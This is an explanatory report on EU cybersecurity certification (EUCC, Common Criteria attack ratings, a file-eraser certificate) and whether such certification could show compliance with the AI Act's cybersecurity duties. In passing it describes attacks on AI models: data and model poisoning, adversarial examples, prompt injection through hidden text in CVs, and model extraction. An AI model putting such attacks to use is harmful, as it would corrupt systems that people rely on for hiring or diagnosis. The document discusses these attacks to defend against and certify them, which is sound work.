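# EU Cybersecurity Act certification as a model for certifying AI

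## How does a product get an EU cybersecurity certificate?

The EU Cybersecurity Act (*Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) set up a common European system for testing digital products and services and certifying their security. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all the others. The Act also gave a permanent mandate to ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, which drafts the detailed certification rules before the European Commission adopts them. Under the EU's AI Act, a cybersecurity certificate can count towards some of the obligations on high-risk AI systems.

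Certification always happens within a scheme, a set of EU rules that specifies which products it covers, which requirements they must meet, which tests apply and who carries them out. A certificate is a document confirming that a product was evaluated against those requirements. The organisations that test products or issue certificates are called conformity assessment bodies. They can be private companies, and each must be accredited by a national accreditation body for at most five years at a time.

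Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law requires it, but the Commission must review at least every two years whether a scheme should become mandatory. A law can also encourage certification without requiring it, by giving certified products a presumption of conformity. Authorities then treat a legal requirement as met unless someone shows otherwise. The Cybersecurity Act does not create this presumption by itself, so another law must provide for it explicitly.

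Article 51 lists the security objectives that a scheme for products must pursue, so far as they apply:

- protecting data against unauthorised access, loss and alteration
- limiting people and programs to what their access rights cover
- keeping checkable records of who used what, and when
- documenting known dependencies and vulnerabilities, and verifying that the product contains no known vulnerabilities
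- restoring service after an incident
- security by design and by default, with up-to-date software and a secure way to update it

### The three assurance levels

A scheme can offer up to three assurance levels. Under Article 52, the level depends on the risk of the product's intended use, meaning how likely an incident is and how much harm it would do.

| Level | Risks and attackers considered | Minimum evaluation | Who issues the certificate |
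|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks of incidents and attacks | Review of the technical documentation | A conformity assessment body |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities; tests that the security functions work correctly | A conformity assessment body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks and tests, plus penetration testing, in which evaluators attack the product themselves | The national cybersecurity certification authority, or a conformity assessment body with its approval or delegation |

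A scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products and issue a statement of conformity on their own responsibility, but only at the "basic" level. In justified cases, a scheme can allow only public bodies to issue certificates at the lower levels. If one of the minimum evaluation activities does not suit a product, evaluators must substitute another with equivalent effect, which leaves some room for unfamiliar technology.

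The European Union defines the assurance level as a basis for confidence that a product meets the scheme's requirements, and adds that the level "does not measure the security" of the product. A "high" certificate means the product was evaluated thoroughly, not that it is necessarily safer than an uncertified rival.

### An EUCC evaluation, step by step

The EUCC was the first scheme adopted. Its rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which dates from 31 January 2024 and has applied since 27 February 2025. Most of its method comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for specifying and evaluating the security of IT products, and from procedures that a group of European authorities had already built around it. Seventeen member states were already using that framework, according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification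 Scheme*.

The EUCC has no "basic" level and forbids self-assessment. A product's level depends on AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria scale from 1 to 5 for how thoroughly evaluators look for exploitable weaknesses. A product evaluated at AVA_VAN 1 or 2 is certified as "substantial", and one evaluated at 3, 4 or 5 is certified as "high".

The manufacturer first defines the target of evaluation, which may be the whole product or only part of it. The certificate or its accompanying report must make clear which.

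The manufacturer then writes a security target, which describes the threats to the product, the assumptions about its surroundings, the security objectives that address the threats, and the detailed requirements that follow from those objectives. Evaluators judge the product against this document, so the manufacturer has a large say in what they examine.

A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for a category of products, such as passport chips or payment terminals. It limits the applicant's freedom to define the security problem the product must address. The profile is itself evaluated and certified, and only a public body, or a certifier with the national authority's approval for that particular profile, may certify it. Where no profile applies, the evaluation starts from the applicant's own definition of the problem. The certification body still has to check that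 the chosen assurance level fits the risk of the intended use.

The requirements come from the Common Criteria catalogue. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, such as keep an audit record. Assurance requirements describe the evidence and testing that give grounds for believing it does so, including design documents, user guidance, procedures for fixing flaws, independent tests and vulnerability analysis. The standard groups assurance requirements into seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A manufacturer can add individual requirements to a level, which evaluators call augmentation.

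The manufacturer then gives the laboratory its evidence, including source code where necessary. The laboratory examines the documents, runs functional tests, searches for vulnerabilities and writes an evaluation technical report. A certification body reviews that report and issues the certificate if neither the laboratory nor the reviewer has an objection. The applicant also has to sign a set of commitments, including that every product it sells with reference to the certificate will be strictly identical to the certified one.

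At the "high" assurance level, the national authority must authorise both the laboratory and the certifier. It interviews them and reviews at least one pilot case. AVA_VAN 4 and 5 are harder still to reach because they normally require a specialist evaluation method that the authorities have already agreed. Such methods exist for smart cards and similar devices, and for "hardware devices with security boxes" such as payment terminals and smart meters. Any other product needs a listed protection profile, or a national authority's exceptional approval of a method the certifier proposes.

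### How evaluators rate an attack

The Common Criteria always define resistance relative to an attacker of a given strength. To measure this, evaluators estimate the effort an attack would take and convert it into points. The Common Evaluation Methodology, the standard's companion volume (ISO/IEC 18045), uses five factors: the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to the product, and equipment the attack requires. The more an attack requires, the more points it scores. Version 3.1 of the methodology translates the totals as follows:

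| Points for the easiest attack | Strongest attacker the product resists | Highest AVA_VAN level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None | None |
| 10–13 | Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate | 4 |
| 25 or more | High | 5 |

Suppose the easiest attack on a device takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) with specialised equipment (4), and needs only public information and unrestricted access (0 for each). The total is 14, so the device can pass AVA_VAN 3 but will fail AVA_VAN 4.

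A certified product can therefore have a known, working attack against it, as long as the attack requires more than the attacker assumed at that level could manage. The standard's term for such a weakness is a residual vulnerability. The points also depend on judgement, because somebody has to estimate how long an attack would take and how much skill it would need. For smart cards and security boxes, the EUCC has separate documents on how to apply the ratings, which should make different laboratories' estimates more comparable. ENISA lists no equivalent documents for general software.

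### One certificate in detail

Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1 is a Windows program that overwrites files so that nobody can recover them. It received a "substantial" certificate on 26 June 2026, with the EAL2 package and AVA_VAN 2. Its security target and certification report are public and short enough to show what a modest certificate involves.

*Blancco File Eraser v8.7.1 Security Target v7* (Zunjurke, 2026), written for the manufacturer, defines the target of evaluation as the program, in three editions, and its manuals. There is no protection profile. The security problem is that ordinary deletion removes only the reference to a file and leaves its contents on the disk. This leads to a single threat, that someone obtains the storage device after an erasure and recovers the contents with software or hardware tools. The only policy is that the program must report the result of each erasure.

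Two functional requirements address these. Under the first (FDP_RIP.1 in the catalogue), the program must make the previous content of files and free space unavailable. Under the second (FAU_GEN.1), it must record what it erased, when, by which method and whether the erasure succeeded. The scope includes six overwriting methods but not Blancco's separate management console, which can produce reports in other formats.

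Four assumptions carry the rest:

- users have training and follow the guidance
- the hardware, firmware and operating system work correctly and have no undocumented side effects that matter for security
- the computer's clock is right
- the customer provides storage for the erasure reports

Hedberg (2026) describes the testing in *Certification Report*. Blancco had tested every functional requirement on all supported versions of Windows. The laboratory repeated a sample of those tests and added its own. It used one edition of the program on Windows 10 Professional and covered all three supported file systems and all six overwriting methods. It also searched public sources for known vulnerabilities. Its penetration tests included interrupting an erasure in various ways and erasing very small and very large files. The product passed all of these checks.

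The laboratory reported issues during its examination that led to a change in the product version in March 2026, according to Zunjurke's note in the document's version history. About fourteen months passed between the first draft of the security target and the certificate.

A buyer learns that version 8.7.1, set up as in the evaluation, met the requirements in its own security target at AVA_VAN 2, provided the four assumptions hold. Hedberg states that the certificate relates only to the moment of issue, is "not an endorsement of the product" and carries no warranty of fitness or of freedom from defects. The report also concludes that the product counters every threat, though the security target names only one.

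Solid-state drives commonly write new data to fresh memory cells, so when a program overwrites a file through Windows, the old data may remain in its original cells. Zunjurke states that the erasure program works through Windows and takes no account of the type of drive. Hedberg lists the file systems in the tests but no drive types. Whether an erased file is gone from a particular drive therefore seems to depend on the platform assumption at least as much as on the program. A buyer would have to read the published documents carefully to work this out, because the label alone doesn't show it.

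The Swedish company atsec was both laboratory and certifier here. The European Commission wants testing and certification done by entities that operate independently of each other, but it also foresees one conformity assessment body doing both, so this is evidently allowed. A buyer therefore relies on atsec's internal separation and on the Swedish supervisors. Other certificates split the roles between companies. For example, TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists a secure chip platform from NXP that the laboratory SGS Brightsight evaluated and TrustCB certified at "high" with AVA_VAN 5.

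### After the certificate

An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. Blancco's certificate runs for the full five years, until 25 June 2031, according to ENISA's *Blancco File Eraser* (2026).

During that time, the manufacturer must watch for vulnerabilities in the product and the components it depends on. The certification body must monitor the products it has certified. National authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year, which is currently a handful of products.

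A manufacturer that learns of a possible vulnerability must record it and analyse its impact, using the points system where that applies. If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity, the manufacturer must report it to the certification body. A residual vulnerability can remain if it is monitored. Any other vulnerability requires a remedy and a review of the certificate, and if no remedy exists, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. For other kinds of non-conformity, the manufacturer has up to 30 days to propose a fix. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a total of one year. A suspended certificate remains valid, but the manufacturer must tell its customers about the suspension.

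A certificate covers one exact version of a product. A manufacturer that wants to keep the certificate for a modified product submits an analysis of the change, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), defines a minor change as one that does not adversely affect the assurance expressed by the certificate, and a major change as one that may. A minor change leads to a maintenance report, and the existing certificate continues. A major change requires a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. Several minor changes can add up to a major one.

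The European Commission cites fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. This makes sense for evaluators, since a hurried fix can break something else. But it also means that fixing a vulnerability can take a product outside its certificate until the laboratory re-evaluates it.

Manufacturers can ease this by having a patch procedure evaluated along with the product. If a patch touches only parts outside the target of evaluation, the manufacturer reports it within five working days and the certificate stays valid. A minor change of a kind agreed in advance goes to the laboratory for review within the same period. For a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the manufacturer may release the patch immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. Blancco's certificate includes no patch procedure, so a new version of the eraser would have to go through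 the ordinary change process.

Threats can also change while the product stays the same. The manufacturer can then ask for a reassessment, and the certification body can start a review for other good reasons. If the product still passes, the body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that lasts longer. If the product fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

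### Which products have certificates

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued the first two EUCC certificates, both at the "high" assurance level. ENISA announced them in *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2 April 2025). The official register, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, has since grown to at least 112 certificates.

Most of the certificates are for small, specialised hardware. ENISA describes all but about six of the 49 entries on one page of the register as smart cards, secure chips, security modules built into computers, or software that runs on such chips. The exceptions include data-centre switches, a family of routers, a smart meter gateway and an operating system built on a very small core. None of the 49 is an AI system. Blancco's eraser falls under "generic software and network products", the category closest to ordinary software.

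## What would a certificate count for under the AI Act?

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under Article 43, the provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that this assessment must demonstrate cybersecurity as well as compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems.

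For most Annex III systems, the provider does this assessment itself. Within Annex III, outside bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, twelve months later than planned. A design on the market before the date that applies to it can stay there without new certification until the provider changes it significantly.

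### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. The full text is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

Accuracy is how well the system does its task. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Robustness covers failures that happen without an attacker. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, and backup systems can help achieve this. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, where biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring system that learns from its own past selections would have this problem.

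Cybersecurity is about deliberate attacks. The system must resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against the following:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail
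- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data
- model flaws, a term with no settled technical meaning

The Act's vocabulary can mislead engineers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of cybersecurity, although machine-learning researchers call it "adversarial robustness". This distinction determines what a cybersecurity certificate can count towards. If an AI system reads X-rays, for example, a certificate could count towards its resistance to maliciously altered images. It could not count towards the system's performance after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, because that falls under robustness.

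Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act does not require protection against every attack, only that the remaining risk be acceptable. The Common Criteria also accept residual vulnerabilities, but they include a scale of attackers. Article 15 has no such scale, so it doesn't settle whether AVA_VAN 2, for example, would be "appropriate" for a system that ranks job applicants.

### The conditions in Article 42(2)

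Article 42(2) of the AI Act uses the option in Article 54(3) of the Cybersecurity Act to give certified high-risk systems a presumption of conformity. The current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, sets several conditions, all of which must be met.

The high-risk AI system must itself have the certificate. The provision refers to certified systems and doesn't mention systems that merely contain a certified part.

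Article 42(2) requires the certificate or statement of conformity to come from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, but it sets no minimum assurance level. If a future scheme allowed self-assessment, a manufacturer's own statement at the "basic" level could carry the same kind of presumption as a "high" certificate from a national authority. The problem doesn't arise yet, because the EUCC forbids self-assessment and was still the only adopted scheme in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*.

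The scheme's reference must also have appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. It is unclear whether any scheme meets this condition. The EUCC regulation appeared there, as all EU regulations do. For harmonised standards, though, the Commission publishes a separate reference linking the standard to a particular law, and Article 42(2) may well require the same for schemes. There is no clear evidence that the Commission has published such a reference for the EUCC. A provider would have to settle this before relying on the presumption.

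Finally, the presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate covers the requirements of Article 15, so somebody has to compare the certificate with the article. Under the EUCC, the relevant text is the security target, so the manufacturer largely decides how far the presumption could reach. A security target that lists only one threat, like the one for Blancco's file eraser, would support only a very narrow presumption.

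Recital 122, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the presumption does not affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy, and confirms that certification remains voluntary. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Recital 122*.

This helps with an inconsistency that Nolte and colleagues found between the two laws. The Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity covers both accidental and deliberate threats, while the AI Act assigns accidents to robustness. A certificate might therefore contain good evidence about, say, recovery from accidental data loss. Nolte and colleagues think Article 42(2)'s reference to certificates suggests the broader definition, which would create ambiguity. The narrower reading seems better, because Recital 122 supports it and, although recitals are not strictly binding, Article 42(2) itself also mentions only the cybersecurity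 requirements.

### An example: a hiring system with a certified chip

A company that sells software for ranking job applications might encrypt and sign its model file and keep the keys in a security module with an EUCC certificate at assurance level "high". The certificate would confirm, under stated assumptions, that the module protects its keys and performs its cryptographic functions correctly.

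| Article 15 duty | What the module's certificate could support | What the company still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Nothing | How well the rankings work, and by which metrics |
| Robustness | Nothing | That the system copes with faults, unusual applications and feedback loops |
| Data poisoning | Nothing | That nobody planted misleading records in the training data |
| Model poisoning | The signature check that reveals later changes to the model file | That the model was clean when the company signed it |
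| Adversarial examples | Nothing | That hidden text in a CV cannot push an applicant up the ranking |
| Confidentiality attacks | Protection of the keys that encrypt the stored model | That nobody can reconstruct the model or its training data from its answers |
| Model flaws | Nothing | That weaknesses in the model's design do not open it to attack |
| Ordinary vulnerabilities | Security of the module itself | Security of the servers, software and user accounts around it |

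The module would sign a poisoned model as reliably as a clean one. It also has no effect on how the model processes a job application, so it would not stop hidden instructions in a CV from influencing the model.

Read literally, Article 42(2) gives the company no presumption even for the entries in the middle column, because the certificate belongs to the module and not to the hiring system. The article mentions "parts thereof", but this refers to parts of the certificate. The company could still use the certificate as ordinary evidence. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component and then an overall judgement of the system, and a component certificate would fit into that process. The company would then have to show that it uses the module in the certified configuration and that the certificate's assumptions hold.

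To earn the presumption of conformity for AI-specific attacks, the company would need a certificate for the whole hiring system, with a security target that lists poisoning, adversarial examples and the other attacks as threats. A laboratory would also have to be able to evaluate the system's claimed resistance to them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

A provider has other ways to show compliance, including through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That law sets security requirements for almost all "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software, including components sold separately, and the remote data processing they rely on. It might not cover a hiring system offered only as a website.

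Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), says when a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. There are three conditions:

- the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements
- the manufacturer's processes meet the corresponding requirements for handling vulnerabilities
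- the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires

The last condition removes much of the apparent shortcut, because a manufacturer must demonstrate the Article 15 level of protection to be treated as having reached it. Under the accompanying recital 51, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The manufacturer therefore mainly avoids duplicate procedures and paperwork. As with certificates, this route does not cover accuracy or robustness.

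The Digital Omnibus added this rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3). The European Union explains in the Omnibus that the purpose was to make the existing rule more visible and that the relationship between the two laws should not change. According to Digital Policy Alert, the paragraph began to apply on 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the first of the duties it helps providers meet.

AI systems covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act normally go through a single conformity assessment under the AI Act's procedure, according to *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* (Jugel, 2025), a presentation by an official of the Commission's AI Office. The exception covers products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical. If the AI Act would let providers assess such products themselves, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures generally apply to the cybersecurity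 part instead. For critical products, these can include a mandatory certificate under the Cybersecurity Act. A certificate could therefore become compulsory for a few high-risk AI systems, although the AI Act itself leaves it voluntary.

### The draft standard

Harmonised standards are the usual way to show compliance with EU product law. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by 30 April 2025.

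The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft, and its text can change. On 7 May 2026 it went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, and publication is listed for 12 January 2027. Publication alone would not create the presumption of conformity.

The draft follows Article 15(5) closely. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. It also sets requirements for testing, including tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. A separate clause deals with generative AI, and the definitions include prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will process. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the documentation.

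CEN-CENELEC limit the draft to AI-specific threats, so it doesn't cover the conventional security of the underlying computers and networks, which is still necessary. Existing certificates are strongest in conventional security, so the hiring company might use the standard for poisoning and hidden instructions, and the module's certificate as evidence on key storage. For the AI-specific part, the standard looks much more practical, because it was written for Article 15 and a provider that assesses itself can apply it without hiring a certification body.

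### General-purpose AI models

Article 42(2) applies only to high-risk AI systems. It does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which the Act regulates in a separate chapter.

Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Nolte and colleagues cite recital 115 for the threats this protection should cover, which include theft or accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised release and the circumvention of safety measures. They found no matching robustness requirement for these models. General-purpose models without systemic risk are subject to neither a cybersecurity nor a robustness requirement.

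A developer of such a model could still obtain a cybersecurity certificate, but it would give no presumption of conformity under Article 42(2). Providers can instead rely on a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, though according to the Omnibus, these codes give no presumption of conformity either.

When a high-risk system runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models and the system's provider has those of Article 15. The provider may need information and technical access that only the developer can give, and the amended Article 25 requires the two to agree on this in writing. Anyone certifying the whole system would also depend on that agreement.

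### Did the AI Act miss an opportunity?

Legal scholar Federica Casarosa argued in *Cybersecurity certification of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the draft AI Act overlapped with the Cybersecurity Act and only hinted at mutual recognition of certificates. Casarosa also argued that the two laws' different approaches to certification risked undermining its purpose of giving people transparent grounds for trust.

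The working group for the EU's planned cloud certification scheme had 20 members from industry and 12 from accreditation bodies and member states, whereas the draft AI Act's board consisted only of national regulators, who could invite outside experts.

Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, renewed the criticism when the Act was almost final. ENISA had a seat on an advisory forum, but Parliament's proposal for a direct dialogue between ENISA and the AI Board had failed. If standards were missing, the Commission could write common specifications without involving any outside stakeholders except that forum, and with no timetable for revising them. Casarosa also objected that Article 15 covered only model training and overlooked attacks after deployment, such as copying a model by observing its answers.

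This last objection doesn't hold against the Act as adopted. Article 15 lists adversarial examples, which are attacks on a model in use, and confidentiality attacks, which include model extraction under the draft standard. The draft standard also supplies much of the detail that Casarosa found missing. The complaint about general-purpose models has more force now, since the Act still leaves the meaning of "adequate" protection largely to other documents.

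The central argument of 2022 still holds. Lawmakers coordinated the AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act through explicit conditions and a shared assessment procedure, but the AI Act's link to the Cybersecurity Act is still one sentence, almost unchanged from the 2021 draft. The draft standard has an annex that relates its contents to the AI Act's requirements. The EUCC, which the Commission adopted before the AI Act became law, has no equivalent, so a provider with an EUCC certificate would have to work out for itself how the certificate relates to those requirements and defend its conclusions to the authorities.

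## Can this kind of evaluation work for AI systems?

ENISA examined this question in a feasibility study on cybersecurity certification for AI. It promised the full report and an open consultation for the first quarter of 2025, but the report doesn't seem to have appeared. The public findings come from two slide decks: *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024), which ENISA presented at a conference of the standards body ETSI, and *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025). Pascu called the results preliminary but "encouraging", and noted that a feasibility study is not a certification scheme.

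For each use case, ENISA considered which laws apply, which security requirements follow from them and which kind of certification might fit. It then assessed the risks, starting from the assets that need protection, such as the training data and the model. It used a planned international standard (ISO/IEC 27090) for AI-specific threats and an existing one (ISO/IEC 27005) for ordinary IT threats. Finally, it estimated the consequences and likelihood of each attack and how capable the attacker would have to be. The results could in principle help choose an AVA_VAN level.

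According to Pascu, certification could cover AI systems if several things existed first:

- AI-specific requirements for the EUCC, and protection profiles that use them
- extension profiles for the planned EU cloud scheme, EUCS
- products designed so that different certificates can be combined
- organisational standards that cover AI threats
- standards for evaluating machine learning
- guidance on assessing the risks of particular AI systems

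ENISA evidently thinks the general framework can stay, but most of the AI-specific content was still missing in early 2025. ETSI supplied some of it in January 2026 by publishing a European standard for securing AI models and systems (EN 304 223), according to the trade site AI CERTs. Evaluators also need methods and pass marks, which are harder to write.

### The osteoporosis example

In one of ENISA's use cases, a private clinic buys access to a cloud-based AI platform and uses it to train a model on patients' X-rays, age, gender and body mass. The clinic sells the resulting tool, which detects osteoporosis, to other clinics.

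ENISA concluded that the tool could be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, in which case the AI Act would also apply. The Cyber Resilience Act would not apply, so the clinic couldn't use it to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. The cloud platform would in principle fall outside the AI Act.

The only certification option that ENISA listed was the cloud scheme. But a cloud certificate would belong to the platform, and the presumption of conformity requires a certificate for the high-risk system itself. The clinic would therefore need an evaluation of its own tool. Under the EUCC, it might look like this:

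| Step | What the clinic might propose | Where it becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | The program that receives X-rays, with one trained version of the model | Another company runs the platform, and leaving it out also leaves out the training |
| Threats | Poisoned training data, X-rays altered to hide or fake the disease, queries that reveal patient data, a swapped model file | Somebody must decide who would attack such a tool and what access they would have |
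| Assumptions | The clinics protect their networks and X-ray archives | If nobody can alter an X-ray, the threat from altered X-rays disappears on paper |
| Functional requirements | Access control, logs, a signature check on the model file, resistance to altered X-rays | The standard catalogue has no requirement for resistance to altered X-rays |
| Evidence | Design documents, source code, records of the training data | The documents describe how the model was built, but not how it will treat every X-ray |
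| Vulnerability analysis | The laboratory attacks the tool | There is no agreed set of attacks, pass mark or guide to rating them |
| Updates | The clinic retrains the model on new X-rays | Every retrained model is a different product version |

The assumptions probably matter most. A clinic could truthfully write that its customers control who can access their X-rays, which would give the laboratory little reason to test the model against altered images. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes the same problem in conventional products. A manufacturer can leave a security function such as login to the customer's own systems. Each such decision may be reasonable, but enough of them "hollow the evaluation out".

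### An AI framework with a certificate

A laboratory has already evaluated an AI framework, the software used to build and run deep-learning models, in this way. In April 2024, the Dutch certifier TrustCB certified version 1.9 of MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework, under the Dutch national scheme. The certificate is at EAL4, with an added requirement on reporting flaws. MindSpore's developers had earlier described version 1.2 as the first AI framework certified under the Common Criteria.

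*Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) lists two security functions, generating adversarial examples and hardening image-recognition models against them. The standard catalogue had no suitable requirements, so Huawei wrote its own under a new class called "Artificial Intelligence". Nine months later, ENISA was still listing such extensions as a prerequisite.

The laboratory, SGS Brightsight, repeated all of Huawei's tests. It also checked how well MindSpore's adversarial examples worked on other AI models. In the penetration tests, it used adversarial examples from other frameworks to attack models that MindSpore had hardened. The evaluators tested for six weeks and found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

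So a laboratory can fit adversarial attacks into an ordinary Common Criteria evaluation. However, Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) limits the evaluation to general methods of attack and hardening, "not the individual models themselves". It also excludes building AI applications with MindSpore and running them. If the clinic trained its osteoporosis model with MindSpore, MindSpore's certificate would not cover that model.

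### What would the laboratory test against?

Common Criteria requirements work best when evaluators can check them item by item. If a firewall's security target lists twelve supported encryption options, the evaluator tries all twelve. Patel, who used to evaluate products at an American laboratory, argues that machine learning doesn't fit this approach because a model's behaviour is "a learned function, not a list". In October 2026, Patel still considered it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should specify or how a laboratory would test it, so a protection profile for trained models probably doesn't exist yet.

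A security target doesn't have to describe everything a product does, so the clinic could make a narrower claim that a laboratory can measure. For example, it could claim that a named set of attacks, each limited to changes that a radiologist wouldn't notice, alters the diagnosis for at most 5% of X-rays. Someone would still have to choose the attacks, the limit on the changes and the percentage.

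Those choices depend heavily on the product. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that "robustness" means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. They compare two published studies of image classifiers for disease detection:

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
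| Main concern | Deliberate manipulation | Patients who differ from those in the training data |
| Test | Six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths | Training on images from a Chinese hospital, then testing on American ones |
| Measure | Diagnostic performance before and after, and how often attacks succeeded | Diagnostic performance before and after |

Both systems use the same general type of neural network for a similar task, but a test designed for one would miss the main risk of the other. Under the AI Act, a cybersecurity certificate could count only towards what the kidney test measures.

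Tamponi and colleagues found the existing and planned robustness standards too general to guide such choices. They propose general standards supplemented by more specific ones for each field, and a regularly updated collection of recommended tests. Protection profiles could provide much of this guidance for security, though a profile for "medical image classifiers" might be too broad.

### What random testing can establish

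Another answer to the missing specification is to measure how often a system fails. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, want this to be the core of every AI conformity assessment. They ask for three things:

- a definition of the intended use that is precise enough for people to draw random samples from it
- minimum performance requirements, derived from the risks
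- a test on independent random samples that had no influence on the training

They reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about a commercially important test would sooner or later reach the developers.

Suppose the clinic tests its tool on 3,000 random X-rays from patients with severe osteoporosis, and the tool misses none of them. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. To lower the limit to 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 X-rays without a failure, each with a reliable diagnosis to compare against.

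This is good evidence about ordinary use, provided that future patients resemble those in the sample, but it is almost no evidence about attacks. An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, and these can be so unusual that a random sample would almost never include them. A model can read nearly every unaltered X-ray correctly and still misread most of the same X-rays after small, calculated changes.

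The laboratory can still use statistics to assess attacks if it samples differently. It could pick 3,000 random X-rays and run the same attack on each one. If the attack never works, its success rate is probably below 0.1%. But the result applies only to that attack with that much computing power, and a better attack might succeed on every image.

Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that protection against attacks matters, but they rank it behind statistical quality. This seems right for most medical tools, since ordinary errors are likely to harm far more patients than attackers will. Because of this ranking, the most developed proposal for testing AI mainly concerns accuracy and robustness rather than cybersecurity.

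### A weakness that everyone knows about

Even at the "substantial" level, evaluators must check for publicly known vulnerabilities. Image classifiers as a class are publicly known to be susceptible to adversarial examples, so hardly any could pass if this requirement were read strictly. Under a looser reading, the laboratory would search for flaws reported in the specific product, find none and consider the check complete. Patel notes that such searches are done by name, so they miss even an outdated software library if nobody told the laboratory that the product contains it.

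A better answer is to treat the weakness as a possible residual vulnerability and rate adversarial examples with the points system, like any other attack. Suppose a proficient person (3 points) can alter an X-ray within a day (0) with free software (0), using public information (0) and unlimited access to a copy of the tool (0). The total is 3, so the tool fails at every level.

If the attack also requires the model's confidential parameters (7 points for sensitive information) and more limited access to the tool (4 points), the total rises to 14, which is enough for AVA_VAN 3. All 11 extra points come from secrecy and restricted access, and the model itself is no harder to fool.

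These points could also disappear quickly, because attackers can sometimes develop an adversarial example on a similar model of their own and then use it on the real one without seeing its parameters. SGS Brightsight tested for this effect when it tried MindSpore's examples on other models. If such a transfer works here, the total drops to 7 and the tool fails again. Laboratories would need shared guidance on such cases, as they already have for smart cards.

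Immature defences are also a problem. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote that much of the work on adversarial examples and data poisoning was still research. Results were often not comparable, so it wasn't always clear what worked under which conditions. They also found that small changes in a model's input can cause large changes in its output, and that the number of possible inputs makes exhaustive testing difficult.

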